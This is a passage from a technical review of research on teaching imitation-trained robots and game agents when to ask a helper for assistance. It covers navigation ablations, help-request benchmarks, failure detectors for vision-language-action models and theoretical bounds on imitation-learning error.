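For "lost", this is 0.245 / (0.538 + 0.139), or about 36 per cent. The same calculation for both conditions gives these approximate counts per 1,000 steps:

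| Condition | Steps where it held | Steps where the robot predicted it | Correct predictions | Missed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 362 | 217 | 167 | 195 |
| Uncertain and wrong | 260 | 100 | 86 | 174 |

In both conditions, the robot greatly underestimated how often it was in trouble, which is what Nguyen and Daumé mean when they call its policy conservative.

These figures measure the robot's predictions about its own situation, not its requests. The robot asked at about 18 per cent of steps, and it is harder to say whether that was too few. The teacher never marks "ask" at a spot where the robot has already asked, which the published figures imply ruled out about a third of the steps. The teacher could have marked "ask" at between 4 and 62 per cent of steps, depending on how much the conditions overlapped.

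The cause of the low recall is also uncertain. A shortage of "ask" labels in training would produce it, as in the earlier example of an informative cue that rarely leads to a request. So would unfamiliar views, or the robot's inability to see the floor plan. Comparing recall in seen and unseen houses would help separate these explanations, but the researchers report recall only for unseen houses.

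### An agent that did not predict why it needed help

In the most relevant ablation, Nguyen and Daumé removed the task of predicting the teacher's conditions and left the robot to learn only whether to ask. In another, they removed what they call the curiosity-encouraging loss. This is an addition to the navigation loss that discourages the robot from repeating its mistakes:

navigation loss = −log π(a* | o) + α × average of log π(a | o) over the wrong actions a already tried

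The average covers wrong actions that the robot took earlier at the same spot while following the same instruction. Minimising the second term makes those actions less probable. The full agent uses α = 1, and setting α to zero removes the term.

The researchers compared these agents on validation tasks, using seven unseen houses that were separate from the ten in the final test. The results with one robot at a time were:

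| Agent | Success in seen houses (%) | Requests per task | Success in unseen houses (%) | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 86.06 | 2.7 | 45.39 | 4.5 |
| Without prediction of the conditions | 69.51 | 4.7 | 45.72 | 8.1 |
| Without the curiosity loss | 86.66 | 2.0 | 39.92 | 7.7 |

In the original tests, the agent that did not predict the conditions had succeeded less often than the full agent in seen houses (72.33 against 87.24 per cent) but slightly more often in unseen ones (47.88 against 45.64 per cent). It was also uncertain and wrong more often, by 5.2 percentage points in seen houses and 6.4 in unseen ones. The researchers inferred that its poorer navigation had been an advantage, because its mistakes gave the help-request policy more examples to learn from.

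With one robot at a time, the advantage in unseen houses shrank from 2.24 points to 0.33, or about 17 tasks out of 5,017. This difference is too small to support any conclusion, especially without repeated training runs to show how much results vary by chance. Nguyen and Daumé nonetheless write that all their conclusions still hold, and Nguyen repeats the inference in the dissertation, next to the 0.33-point difference.

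Removing condition prediction may still have some benefit in unseen houses. The agent without it finished an average of 6.56 metres from the nearest goal there, compared with 8.21 metres for the full agent, a larger difference than in the original tests. Removing it also lost the agent more than 16 points in seen houses but none in unseen ones, so whatever the full agent gained from predicting the conditions did not help it in new houses.

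But extra "ask" labels are only one possible reason. The researchers did not report how many labels either agent received in training. They compared how often the two agents were uncertain and wrong during validation, after training. Navigation and asking also use separate networks, and the researchers removed a loss from the asking network. This probably changed the robot's requests first, and then its navigation, by changing the episodes it learned from.

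If that robot also asked more often during training, it would have had more practice at following directions and less at finding its own way. This could explain why it did worse in familiar houses yet kept up in unfamiliar ones, where following directions was the main difficulty. The explanation would hold even if the help-request policy learned nothing from the extra labels.

### Training the two policies separately

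The conflict that Nguyen and Daumé describe follows from their training method, even if the ablation does not demonstrate its effects. Researchers can avoid the conflict by training the navigation policy first and then freezing it. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) does this with a robot that navigates to a given point. A second policy learns from rewards when to hand control to a human operator, with a penalty for unnecessary human action. Because the navigation policy is frozen, the need for help does not shrink while the second policy learns. However, if both policies train in the same houses, the second may still encounter few failures.

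In the later study with Bisk, Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this problem as well. They trained a navigation policy in 36 houses, froze it, and then trained the help-request policy in a mixture of those houses and 18 new ones. In the second stage, they also gave the robot less detailed descriptions of its surroundings, to imitate the poorer perception of a robot in the real world. As a result, the robot was often in difficulty while the help-request policy was learning.

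Training with help can also damage navigation. In *Good Time to Ask* (2022), an agent looks for objects and can ask a teacher to point out the target when it is in view. With the teacher absent at test time, an agent trained with this feedback succeeded in 4.8 per cent of tasks with familiar scenes and objects, and in none with unfamiliar ones. An agent trained without it succeeded in 35.2 and 11.9 per cent respectively. Plentiful help in training may therefore create a different problem, because the agent can come to depend on it.

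### The timing and the number of requests

The results for the agent without the curiosity loss count against the simplest version of the memorisation explanation, in which an agent learns not to ask for help because it does well in familiar houses. This agent did as well as the full agent in seen houses while making fewer requests, and Nguyen and Daumé suggest that removing the loss slightly improved its ability to memorise. If the explanation were right, it should have been especially reluctant to ask in unfamiliar houses, but it made 7.7 requests per task there, compared with the full agent's 4.5, and succeeded less often.

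Many of its requests were probably wasted. In the final test in unseen houses, it made about 40 per cent of them at places it had already visited on the same task, compared with 11 per cent for the full agent. If those shares also applied in validation, the two agents made nearly the same number of requests per task at new places, about 4.6 and 4.0. An agent that walks in circles meets the same helpers repeatedly, so a high number of requests can mean that it is lost.

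In unseen houses, two other ablated agents, each missing part of the network's memory system, also made more requests and succeeded less often than the full agent. They made 7.3 and 8.5 requests per task and succeeded in 40.60 and 38.69 per cent of tasks.

The robot that asked at random also made more requests than the learned policy in unseen houses, and it scored 9.5 points lower. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers halved the weight of the curiosity loss for random asking after training collapsed at full weight. Removing the loss altogether lowered the learned policy's score by 3.5 points in the same test, which suggests that halving it explains only part of the difference.

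The later study by Nguyen and colleagues better isolates the timing of requests. Their robot could ask for a description of its location, a description of its goal, or an easier intermediate goal. They compared the learned policy for making requests with a largely random one. Both used the same frozen navigation policy and made almost exactly the same average number of requests of each kind. In unseen houses, the robot succeeded in 19.8 per cent of tasks with the learned policy and 12.7 per cent with the random one. Since the request counts were nearly equal, the learned policy must have made its requests at better moments.

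The number of requests can also matter. When Nguyen and colleagues let the robot break an intermediate goal into smaller ones, it asked for 5.0 such goals per task instead of 1.7, and its success in unseen validation houses rose from 21.6 to 33.5 per cent. Its success on new errands in familiar houses fell slightly, from 86.9 to 83.2 per cent. In HANNA, however, the agents that asked most in unseen houses did either no better than the full agent or clearly worse. The full agent missed more than half of the steps at which it was lost, but the ablations give no reason to think that simply asking more often would have helped.

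## Tests of help-request methods in conditions the agent has not met

In both navigation studies, the help-request policy learned from the agent's mistakes in its training houses, and those mistakes became rarer as the agent improved. Other researchers have looked for ways to teach an agent that has already mastered its training tasks when to ask for help. Most of them get mistakes from another source, and a few don't use mistakes at all. If agents ask too rarely because the policy has too few mistakes to learn from, adding more should help.

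### Predicting errors on data a network has fitted

The same shortage arises in image classification. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) wanted to predict when a classifier would be wrong. They trained the classifier, froze it, and then trained a second network on its internal features to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to each image's correct class. The classification must be right if the classifier gives the correct class a probability above one half, and wrong if that probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

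This target helps when errors are scarce. A classifier that gets 99 of 100 training images right provides only one example labelled "wrong", but some of the other 99 are near misses, and their lower probabilities tell the second network what trouble looks like. Corbière and colleagues also tried plain right-or-wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the score for detecting errors fell from 49.9 to 48.0 per cent. (The score is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so higher is better.)

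They attribute the small number of errors to overfitting, so they tried training the second network on images that the classifier had not seen. Setting aside a tenth of the images for this mostly lowered the score. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 57.3 to 33.4 per cent with one classifier and from 43.9 to 34.2 with another. It rose only on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, from 73.68 to 73.85.

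The number of errors explains most of this. A tenth of the images can produce as many errors as the other nine tenths only if the classifier's error rate on them is nine times as high. The MNIST classifiers were more than 97 per cent accurate on both parts, so the small held-out set contained very few errors. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.6 per cent on the training images and 66.0 per cent on the held-out ones. For every 1,000 images, this is about 40 errors among the 900 training images and 34 among the 100 held-out ones.

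The second network detected errors better than the classifier's own confidence did on every dataset, even when it learned only from images the classifier had fitted. Having few errors to learn from therefore makes the task harder but not impossible. However, the test images were of the same kind as the training images, which is much easier than what a robot faces in an unfamiliar house.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, avoided the shortage by changing what counts as a mistake. Their simulated car has a driving policy that imitates a program, and a safety policy that decides when to return control to the program. A step is unsafe if the driving policy's steering differs from the program's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose this threshold so that about a fifth of the initial training examples would count as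 unsafe, which ensures plenty of examples of both labels at the start.

The safety policy was trained on the driving policy's training recordings and a separate set. Zhang and Cho argue that the separate set makes the safety policy more reliable in unfamiliar situations, although they did not test it without that set. On three tracks not used in training, a driving policy trained by behaviour cloning alone drove perfectly with the safety policy in place. The program had control 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic.

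As further rounds of training improved the driving, the safety policy handed over less often. After the third round the car could complete its laps without any help, so the drop in handovers was not a sign of conservatism. The safety policy seems to have relied on other cars and sharp bends as cues, and these look much the same on any track.

### Practice in places the agent has not seen

For a navigating robot, the equivalent of a held-out set is a group of houses in which the navigation policy has never trained. In the earlier example, a cue was ten times more likely when the robot needed help than when it did not. In the training houses, the robot had only a 17 per cent chance of needing help when the cue appeared, so it never asked. If the robot needs help at 30 per cent of steps in the held-out houses, the odds given the cue are 3:7 × 10 = 30:7, or an 81 per cent chance. A help-request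 policy trained in those houses will therefore learn to ask when the cue appears.

*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) used this arrangement. The researchers trained an agent to find objects in 45 simulated home scenes, froze it, and trained a help-request policy in the other 15 training scenes. They tested both in scenes that neither had seen. When the agent asks for help, the helper takes over its movements, so the agent does not have to interpret directions. The help-request policy raised success from 52 to 86 per cent, with the helper making about 13 per cent of the moves.

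The agent also timed its requests well. With the helper in control for 17 per cent of the steps, it succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time. An agent that got help at random steps needed help for 41 per cent of the steps to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, even though its navigation policy had trained in all the scenes. Setting scenes aside also had little effect on success, which fell by 2 percentage points with only six scenes for the help-request policy.

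People made slightly worse helpers than the program. In 131 tasks, the agent succeeded in 81.6 per cent with human helpers, 87.7 per cent with the program and 55.7 per cent on its own. Some people ended the task when they could see the object but were still too far from it.

Singh and colleagues trained the help-request policy by trial and error, with a penalty of 10 for failing the task, 1 for the first request and 0.01 for each step the helper takes. If the helper always succeeds and takes n steps, asking is worthwhile when

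10 × chance of failure without help > 1 + 0.01n

With n = 17, about the average in one of their experiments, the agent should ask for help once its chance of failure exceeds 11.7 per cent. An imitator that copies the likelier label asks only when "ask" is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct. The penalties alone would therefore make an agent ask at a 17 per cent chance of failure, where the imitator in the cue example did not. However, the agent must fail often enough in training to learn this. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of its training episodes, whatever the cue, would learn from the same penalties never to ask.

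A help-request policy seems to adapt to the navigator's competence during training. When Singh and colleagues replaced the trained navigator with one that moved at random, the new help-request policy left 99 per cent of the steps to the helper. By the same logic, a policy trained alongside a navigator in scenes the navigator had mastered should learn to ask for very little help. Singh and colleagues did not run that comparison, so their results show that held-out scenes are sufficient for training the policy, but not that they are necessary.

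Their navigator had learned from rewards. In the later study with Bisk, Nguyen and colleagues instead trained the navigator with DAgger. They then froze it and trained the help-request policy, partly in new houses. In other houses the agent had not seen, requesting help raised its success rate from 3.0 to 19.8 per cent. The agent also asked for about 3.5 times as many intermediate goals there as when it looked for new objects in familiar houses.

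An imitator can therefore learn to ask for help more often in unfamiliar places. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not separate the effect of the new houses from that of the poorer descriptions they gave the agent at that stage.

Penalising an agent for asking for help can make it give up. In one test, each request and each movement carried a penalty of 0.5, and the agent ended every task at the first step and failed. With lower penalties, it asked for intermediate goals more often and succeeded more often, mainly in unseen houses.

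Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used recorded failures instead of new attempts in an experiment with a physical robot. They trained a policy on 134 simulated episodes of a robot exploring tunnels with narrow passages and dead ends where it got stuck. The policy learned when a person's help was likely to get the robot moving again. They then tested the policy with 20 people, each supervising a four-legged robot outdoors while checking its object detections.

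| | No alerts | Alerts from fixed rules | Alerts from learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored in ten minutes (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help (%) | – | 47 | 63 |

The learned policy asked for help less often than the rules did and achieved more. This suggests that good timing of requests transfers from simulated tunnels to a real outdoor site. The experiment does not test memorisation, because conventional mapping and planning software drove the robot, not an imitation-trained policy that could have memorised its training episodes.

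### A weakened copy of the agent

Held-out houses are useful only if spare houses and a helper are available during training. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) consider a harder case in which neither is available. Their agent masters its training tasks and never needs help with them. At test time, it faces unfamiliar tasks with a helper it has never worked with, and a help-request policy decides at each step whether the agent or the helper should act.

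YRC-Bench, short for "Yield and Request Control", is a benchmark for testing help-request methods in conditions the agent has not met. It has 19 environments, made up of three grid worlds, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. In one grid world, for example, the agent learns to find a key and open a door on a five-by-five grid, and the test uses an eight-by-eight grid. In the robot-arm tasks, the test introduces new shapes and colours. The agents learned from rewards in the grid worlds and games, and from 100 demonstrations in the robot-arm tasks.

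A help-request policy loses points whenever it calls the helper:

score for a step = reward − α × R (with the second term only if the helper acts)

R is the average reward per step that the helper earns on the test tasks, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for calling the helper. At α = 1, a policy that always calls the helper scores about zero. Since users differ in how much they mind being asked, the researchers computed each policy's average score at several values of α and summarised the results by the area under the resulting curve.

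Choosing a help-request policy before the test is difficult because the agent almost never fails on the training tasks, so asking for help there only lowers its score. If the candidates are rules of the form "ask when confidence falls below c", the best value of c on those tasks is one that makes the agent never ask. The 2018 navigation study had the same problem, but in training a network rather than in choosing a rule.

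Danesh and colleagues get round it by simulating the test with the materials they have:

1. They train the agent until it masters the training tasks.
2. They train a second copy less thoroughly, so that it often fails at those same tasks.
3. The copy attempts the training tasks, with the full agent as its helper.
4. They try every candidate help-request policy in this arrangement and keep the one with the highest score.
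5. At test, that policy decides when the full agent should call the real helper.

Each participant in the real test has a substitute:

| Role | Real test | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New tasks | Training tasks |
| Agent that may need help | Full agent | Weakened copy |
| Helper | Expert at the new tasks | Full agent |

Ideally, the copy would do exactly as well on the training tasks as the full agent does on the test tasks. This requires knowing roughly how badly the full agent will do at test. The researchers consider this a minimal assumption, since nobody can predict performance under an entirely unknown change.

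In practice, the researchers accepted a looser match. The copy could score up to five times the full agent's test score, as long as it scored no more than half the full agent's training score. If the full agent earned 8 points in training and 1 at test, a copy that earned 4 would qualify. Such a copy needs far less help than the real agent will, so a rule chosen for it may well lead the real agent to ask too rarely. The researchers left out environments where they could not meet even these conditions, and they observed that the method worked poorly in many of those.

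They describe the weakened copy as one that has trained on a limited number of tasks. In the robot-arm environments it learned from only 10 demonstrations, but in the games and grid worlds they halved its training time instead. This difference could matter because an agent that stopped training early is likely to be unsure of itself, whereas a fully trained agent may be confident and wrong in an unfamiliar place. A threshold that catches the copy's hesitations would miss the full agent's confident mistakes.

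The researchers compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. Methods that used the simulated test had the best score in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule such as always asking for help or deciding by coin toss did best. No method came first in more than three environments. One of the stronger methods asked at random at a rate chosen in the simulated test.

An "oracle" policy, trained by trial and error on the test tasks with the real helper, gives an estimate of how much better a policy could do, though it is not a practical method. The gap between the oracles and the ordinary methods was largest in the robot-arm tasks, where the agents had learned from demonstrations. In a task of packing pairs of objects, the best ordinary method scored 0.73 and the weakest oracle 0.83. In the other four, the oracles led by at least 21 to 40 per cent, depending on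 the task.

Danesh and colleagues then replaced one part of the method at a time. Choosing among the same candidates with the real test instead of the simulated one barely changed scores in most environments. Replacing the candidates with those from the oracle's training raised scores substantially in 10 of the 19.

The policies still fell well short when the threshold was chosen on the real test tasks, because the rules could not pick out the right moments to ask. Choosing the threshold this way sets the rate of asking as well as any threshold can, which removes any bias the training tasks introduced. The result therefore suggests that a bias against asking is not the main obstacle here.

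Danesh and colleagues blame the simplicity of the rules, most of which compare a single number with a threshold. They may be right, but the oracle could learn more complicated rules and also learned them from mistakes on the test tasks themselves. A fairer comparison would train an equally flexible policy on the weakened copy's mistakes. The benchmark allows training without access to the test, but they leave this for future work.

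### An agent that did not notice the coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows more clearly why confidence can be a poor guide. It used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. At test it could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which is known as goal misgeneralisation.

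The agent had learned from rewards. It followed a general rule, "run to the right", that worked in every training level, so its problem was not memorisation of individual levels. The rule failed in the test levels, although the agent could still run and jump.

Trinh and colleagues gave the agent a helper and let it ask for help whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. They set the thresholds using runs on training levels, which the agent had mastered. None of the help-request policies learned from the agent's mistakes. With all five measures of uncertainty, the agent did better than it did without asking, even when requests were rare. But it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when the coin came into view.

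When the threshold was set so that the agent's confidence fell below it at 20 per cent of steps in training, the agent requested help at about 20 per cent of steps at test. Other thresholds gave the same pattern. The agent was therefore about as confident in levels where it was heading for the wrong place as in levels where it was heading for the right one. No threshold can correct this, because the confidence values are similar in both situations.

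The researchers also tried a program that detects unusual observations. It did better with the agent's internal features than with the raw image, but neither version beat asking for help at random. Random requests did clearly better than requests based on uncertainty, probably because more of them came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

For comparison, Trinh and colleagues trained two help-request policies directly on the test levels. One received the image, and requested help at 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and at none when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features, and requested help at 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mainly near ledges, where many of the coins were. They conclude that the internal features probably did not represent the coin. During training, the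 agent could collect every coin by running to the right, so it did not need to detect them.

Yet even the policy that could not detect the coin did far better than random asking. It had learned from the agent's mistakes on the test levels that help was useful at ledges. A help-request policy may therefore find a workable substitute for a missing cue, provided it can practise where the mistakes happen. In YRC-Bench, too, oracles that saw the raw observations did better in 15 of 19 environments than those that relied on the agent's internal state.

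### Robot arms in changed surroundings

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, that turns images and an instruction into movements. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to judge from a VLA's uncertainty whether the VLA needed help. They first adapted the VLA to a toy kitchen by training it to imitate human demonstrations. They then recorded 160 of the VLA's attempts at familiar tasks, and a person labelled each step where the VLA's action made no progress as needing help.

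These were new attempts at familiar tasks, not the demonstrations that the VLA had fitted, and many of them failed. The researchers tested the network on similar attempts and on 469 others in which objects were in new positions or were new to the robot. The first two rows below are estimates calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, using the same formula as for HANNA.

| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
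|---|---|---|
| Steps that needed help (%) | 27 | 43 |
| Steps at which the network would ask (%) | 27 | 25 |
| Precision (%) | 80 | 73 |
| Recall (%) | 78 | 43 |

The robot needed help much more often in the changed conditions, but the network would have asked for it slightly less often. The network's behaviour resembles that of the conservative agent in the 2018 explanation, but the cause must be different, because examples of needing help were not rare in training. They made up about a quarter of the steps.

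The fall in recall from 78 to 43 per cent points to another cause. If the robot had only needed help more often, with the same warning signs as before, recall would have stayed at 78 per cent. The warning signs themselves had therefore changed or weakened. The HANNA results lacked this comparison.

Training on the changed conditions seems to help. Karli and colleagues also trained the network on a mixture of familiar and changed episodes, and its recall on other episodes from the mixture was 70 per cent. If all the episodes were about equally long, the network trained only on familiar episodes would have had a recall of about 49 per cent on the mixture. Karli and colleagues describe the extra data as bringing no consistent benefit, because the network scored slightly higher on the easier test of familiar episodes alone when it had trained only on those.

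In a separate test on simulated tasks, the additional episodes raised recall from 39 to 72 per cent, although results varied widely between repetitions. These episodes made the training set larger as well as more varied, so the improvement cannot be attributed to variety alone.

The kind of label also matters. When the researchers labelled each episode only as a success or a failure, without marking which steps needed help, the network's recall in familiar conditions was just 19 per cent, even though it was trained on the same failures. They describe this version as more conservative.

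An agent can easily avoid asking for help too rarely if there is no limit on how often it asks. Karli and colleagues tried thresholds designed to miss no more than 20 per cent of the steps that needed help. In the changed conditions, a threshold based on entropy still caught 75 per cent of these steps, but the agent asked for help at about seven in ten steps overall.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a failure detector on the internal layers of a vision-language-action model, using the part of each episode before a failure. The detector has upper limits on its rates of missed failures and false alarms. On unseen tasks, the actual rates stayed within those limits in up to 86 per cent of runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for other methods. This model's internal state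 evidently contained signs of trouble that carried over to new tasks.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failure, so it can be used with a VLA that never failed in training. Many VLAs plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the beginning of it and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Half of the detector checks whether the overlapping sections agree, and treats disagreement as a sign of trouble. However, a robot that confidently pursues the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent, could produce plans that agree perfectly.

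### Too few mistakes or too little information

If memorisation explains the poor generalisation, a help-request policy should do better when it is trained on tasks where the agent still makes mistakes. The results of Singh and colleagues, and of Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, fit that prediction. But both groups also switched from imitation to rewards, which changes how certain an agent has to be before it asks for help. Neither group trained a matching policy only on tasks the agent had mastered.

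Other results show that agents can be poor at asking for help even when they have plenty of mistakes to learn from. The network in the toy kitchen was trained on many failures but still missed most failures when the objects changed. In YRC-Bench, choosing the threshold on the test tasks themselves made little difference. In CoinRun, the agent's confidence barely indicated whether it was heading for the coin. An agent in a new place may therefore fail to ask for help because it cannot detect that anything is wrong, however many "ask" labels it received in training.

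That possibility is also consistent with the 2018 ablation, where the robot did badly with the two rules that required the floor plan. More mistakes in training might still have taught it to recognise when it was likely to be lost, as the CoinRun policy learned to ask for help near ledges.

Researchers could test the two explanations with little extra work by using the set-up from Singh and colleagues. They could train one help-request policy in 15 of the 45 scenes where the frozen navigator was trained and another in the 15 scenes it had never seen, keeping the penalties, helper and inputs the same. If the problem is a shortage of mistakes to learn from, the policy trained in familiar scenes should ask for help less often in new scenes than the other policy, and miss more of the moments when the agent needs it. If both policies miss the same moments, the navigator's internal state probably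 lacks the information they need.

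## What the theory of imitation learning guarantees

Theorists have derived upper limits on how much worse than its teacher an imitator can do once it acts alone, based on how well it copies the teacher. A few results also limit how often the agent asks for help. Nearly all of these guarantees assume that training and test take place in the same environment, so most don't apply in an unfamiliar house, where they would be very useful.

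### How one mistake can spoil an errand

Suppose an errand takes T steps, and each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1. After behaviour cloning, the robot disagrees with the teacher on an average fraction ε of the steps in teacher-led tours. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its extra cost, compared with the teacher's, can grow with the square of the errand's length:

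extra cost ≤ T²ε

Until the robot first disagrees with the teacher, it is on a route the teacher would also have taken, so the error rate ε from the tours still applies. The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the first disagreement the rate no longer applies, and at worst the robot gets every remaining step wrong, making at most T mistakes. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε.

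With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, the limit is 4, so a robot that agrees with its teacher on 99 steps in 100 may still lose the equivalent of 4 steps in 20. If each mistake affected only its own step, the loss would be Tε, or 0.2.

Ross and colleagues point out that some problems are this bad. In the mug errand, suppose the robot takes the wrong door at the first step on a fifth of its errands, but otherwise agrees with the teacher everywhere on the teacher's route. Its average error rate over the 20 steps is 0.2/20 = 0.01. If it never finds its way back, it loses all 20 steps on those errands, so its average loss per errand is exactly 4 steps. If it instead had a 1 per cent chance at every step of making a mistake it can't recover from, the average loss would be 1.97 steps.

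These are worst-case results, and an agent can do better because many mistakes are easy to undo. The bound also stops being informative on long tasks. At T = 100 and ε = 0.01, it is 100 mistakes, the most an agent could make in 100 steps.

### What DAgger needs

DAgger lets the robot act during training, so ε can now stand for its error rate in the situations it reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues also define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that

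extra cost ≤ uTε

The proof compares a series of errands in which the robot acts for the first few steps and the teacher finishes. Giving the robot one more step raises the cost only if it disagrees with the teacher at that step, and by at most u. After T such additions the robot is acting alone, and the cost has risen by at most uTε in total.

If a wrong turn takes at most two steps to undo, then u = 2 and the limit for the 20-step errand falls from 4 to 0.4. But if a door locks behind the robot, u can be as large as 20, and the limit is 4 again. DAgger therefore reduces the extra cost to order Tε only where the teacher could recover quickly from the robot's mistakes.

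The error rate ε must also be small, so there must be a policy that can fit the teacher's labels in all the situations that come up in training. Such a policy may not exist if the teacher uses a floor plan that the robot cannot see. The learning method must be "no-regret", meaning its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues prove this for bounded, strongly convex losses, which are roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so the proof does not strictly cover the agents in this report.

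DAgger also needs a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT if each round supplies unlimited episodes, and to u²T² if each supplies only a few. The teacher's share of control must shrink towards zero over those rounds. In the 2018 navigation study, the teacher decided when to ask for help throughout training, so the help-request policy was trained in a way closer to behaviour cloning.

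### Fitting whole episodes

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning can do much better than T²ε suggests if it uses the log loss, −log π(a* | o). Summed over an episode, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose the teacher's entire sequence of actions, given the situations in that episode. Minimising it therefore fits the policy to whole episodes, and the analysis does not have to multiply a per-step error rate by T.

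Their limit on the extra cost does not depend on T under these assumptions:

- The n training episodes are independent, and the teacher recorded them in the environment where the robot will act.
- The set of policies that training chooses from, Π, contains the teacher's own policy.
- The complexity of that set does not grow with T. For a finite set the measure is log |Π|. Using one rule throughout the episode helps to meet this condition, while learning a separate rule for each step generally violates it.
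- The total cost of an episode has a maximum M that does not grow with T, for example because the robot either finds the mug or fails.

If the teacher is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − r

extra cost ≤ constant × M × log(|Π| / r) / n

This result follows from a simple argument when all the policies in Π are deterministic too. A single disagreement with the teacher makes the log loss infinite, so training keeps only policies that reproduce all n tours. If a policy departs from the teacher somewhere on more than a fraction δ of possible tours, the chance that it reproduces n random tours is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−δn). The chance that at least one such policy in Π reproduces all n tours is therefore at most |Π| e^(−δn). Setting that equal to r gives δ = log(|Π| / r) / n.

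With a million candidate policies, 1,000 tours and r = 0.01, δ is 18.4/1,000, or 1.8 per cent. If a failed errand has a total cost of 1, the robot's extra cost is at most 0.018, whether the errand takes 20 steps or 2,000. If each step can have a cost of 1, then M = T, and the limit is 0.37 for 20 steps and grows with T, not T².

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gives the rates for costs summed over steps as T log |Π| / n for a deterministic teacher and T √(log |Π| / n) for one that acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, letting the agent act during training cannot in general improve on training with the log loss.

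This is consistent with the T²ε limit. A robot with a 1 per cent error rate per step may depart from the teacher on 20 per cent of 20-step tours, which is where the loss of 4 steps came from. Foster and colleagues limit the share of tours with a departure directly, from the number of tours.

Their result also implies that a perfect fit to the training episodes is reassuring only if the number of episodes is large compared with log |Π|. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 policies, and the logarithm of that is about 22 million, so the simple formula gives no useful limit with fewer than 22 million episodes. Foster and colleagues use a finer measure that treats nearly identical policies as one. Even by that measure, a network that can memorise arbitrary labels for every training episode has too rich a set of policies for a guarantee of this kind.

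The assumption that Π contains the teacher's policy fits navigation poorly, because the teacher has the floor plan. Π may contain a perfect copy of the teacher's behaviour in the training houses only because it contains policies that memorise those houses. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reviews results for cases where Π lacks the teacher's policy. In those cases, imitation from recordings alone has an unavoidable penalty that depends on how well the recordings cover the relevant situations, and letting the agent act during training can again be an advantage.

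### Continuous actions

The navigation robot chooses among six actions, so it can match its teacher exactly. A car's steering angle or a robot arm's movement is a real number, which an imitator can approximate but will almost never match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get within about 1/n of a smooth function after n exact examples and still be wrong every time if only an exact match counts. In that case ε equals 1, which makes the T²ε limit useless. The log-loss result also depends on exact matches, so it fails too.

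An imitator's small departures from the teacher's actions can grow quickly. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed control problems in which the imitator's error when acting alone for T steps is at least of the order of 1.05ᵀ times its error on the teacher's trajectories, up to a ceiling. That factor is 2.7 after 20 steps, 132 after 100 and about 17,000 after 200. In these systems, disturbances die away both without control and under the teacher's control. But the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and control that stabilises one destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a problem, applying no control eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

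This result applies to policies that have no memory, respond smoothly to the current state, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from the teacher's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. Ordinary behaviour cloning does work if the demonstrations are varied enough.

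Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two common remedies. In action chunking, the robot plans several movements at once and carries them out without looking again. If the system is stable on its own, fairly short chunks keep the error within a constant multiple of the error on the teacher's demonstrations, however long the episode. In noise injection, someone slightly disturbs the teacher's movements during some demonstrations and records the actions the teacher intended. The recordings show how to recover from small errors, which prevents errors from growing exponentially in smooth systems that the teacher can stabilise. Unlike DAgger, noise injection needs only one round of data collection.

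Many VLAs instead divide each movement into a finite number of bins, which makes exact matches possible again, so the log loss works as before. Cao and Xie prove that rounding reduces performance by an amount of order T² times the rounding error, if the system is stable and the policy varies smoothly. They also construct a case in which a learned division into bins has a small rounding error on the teacher's route but greatly reduces performance when the robot acts alone, even with unlimited data.

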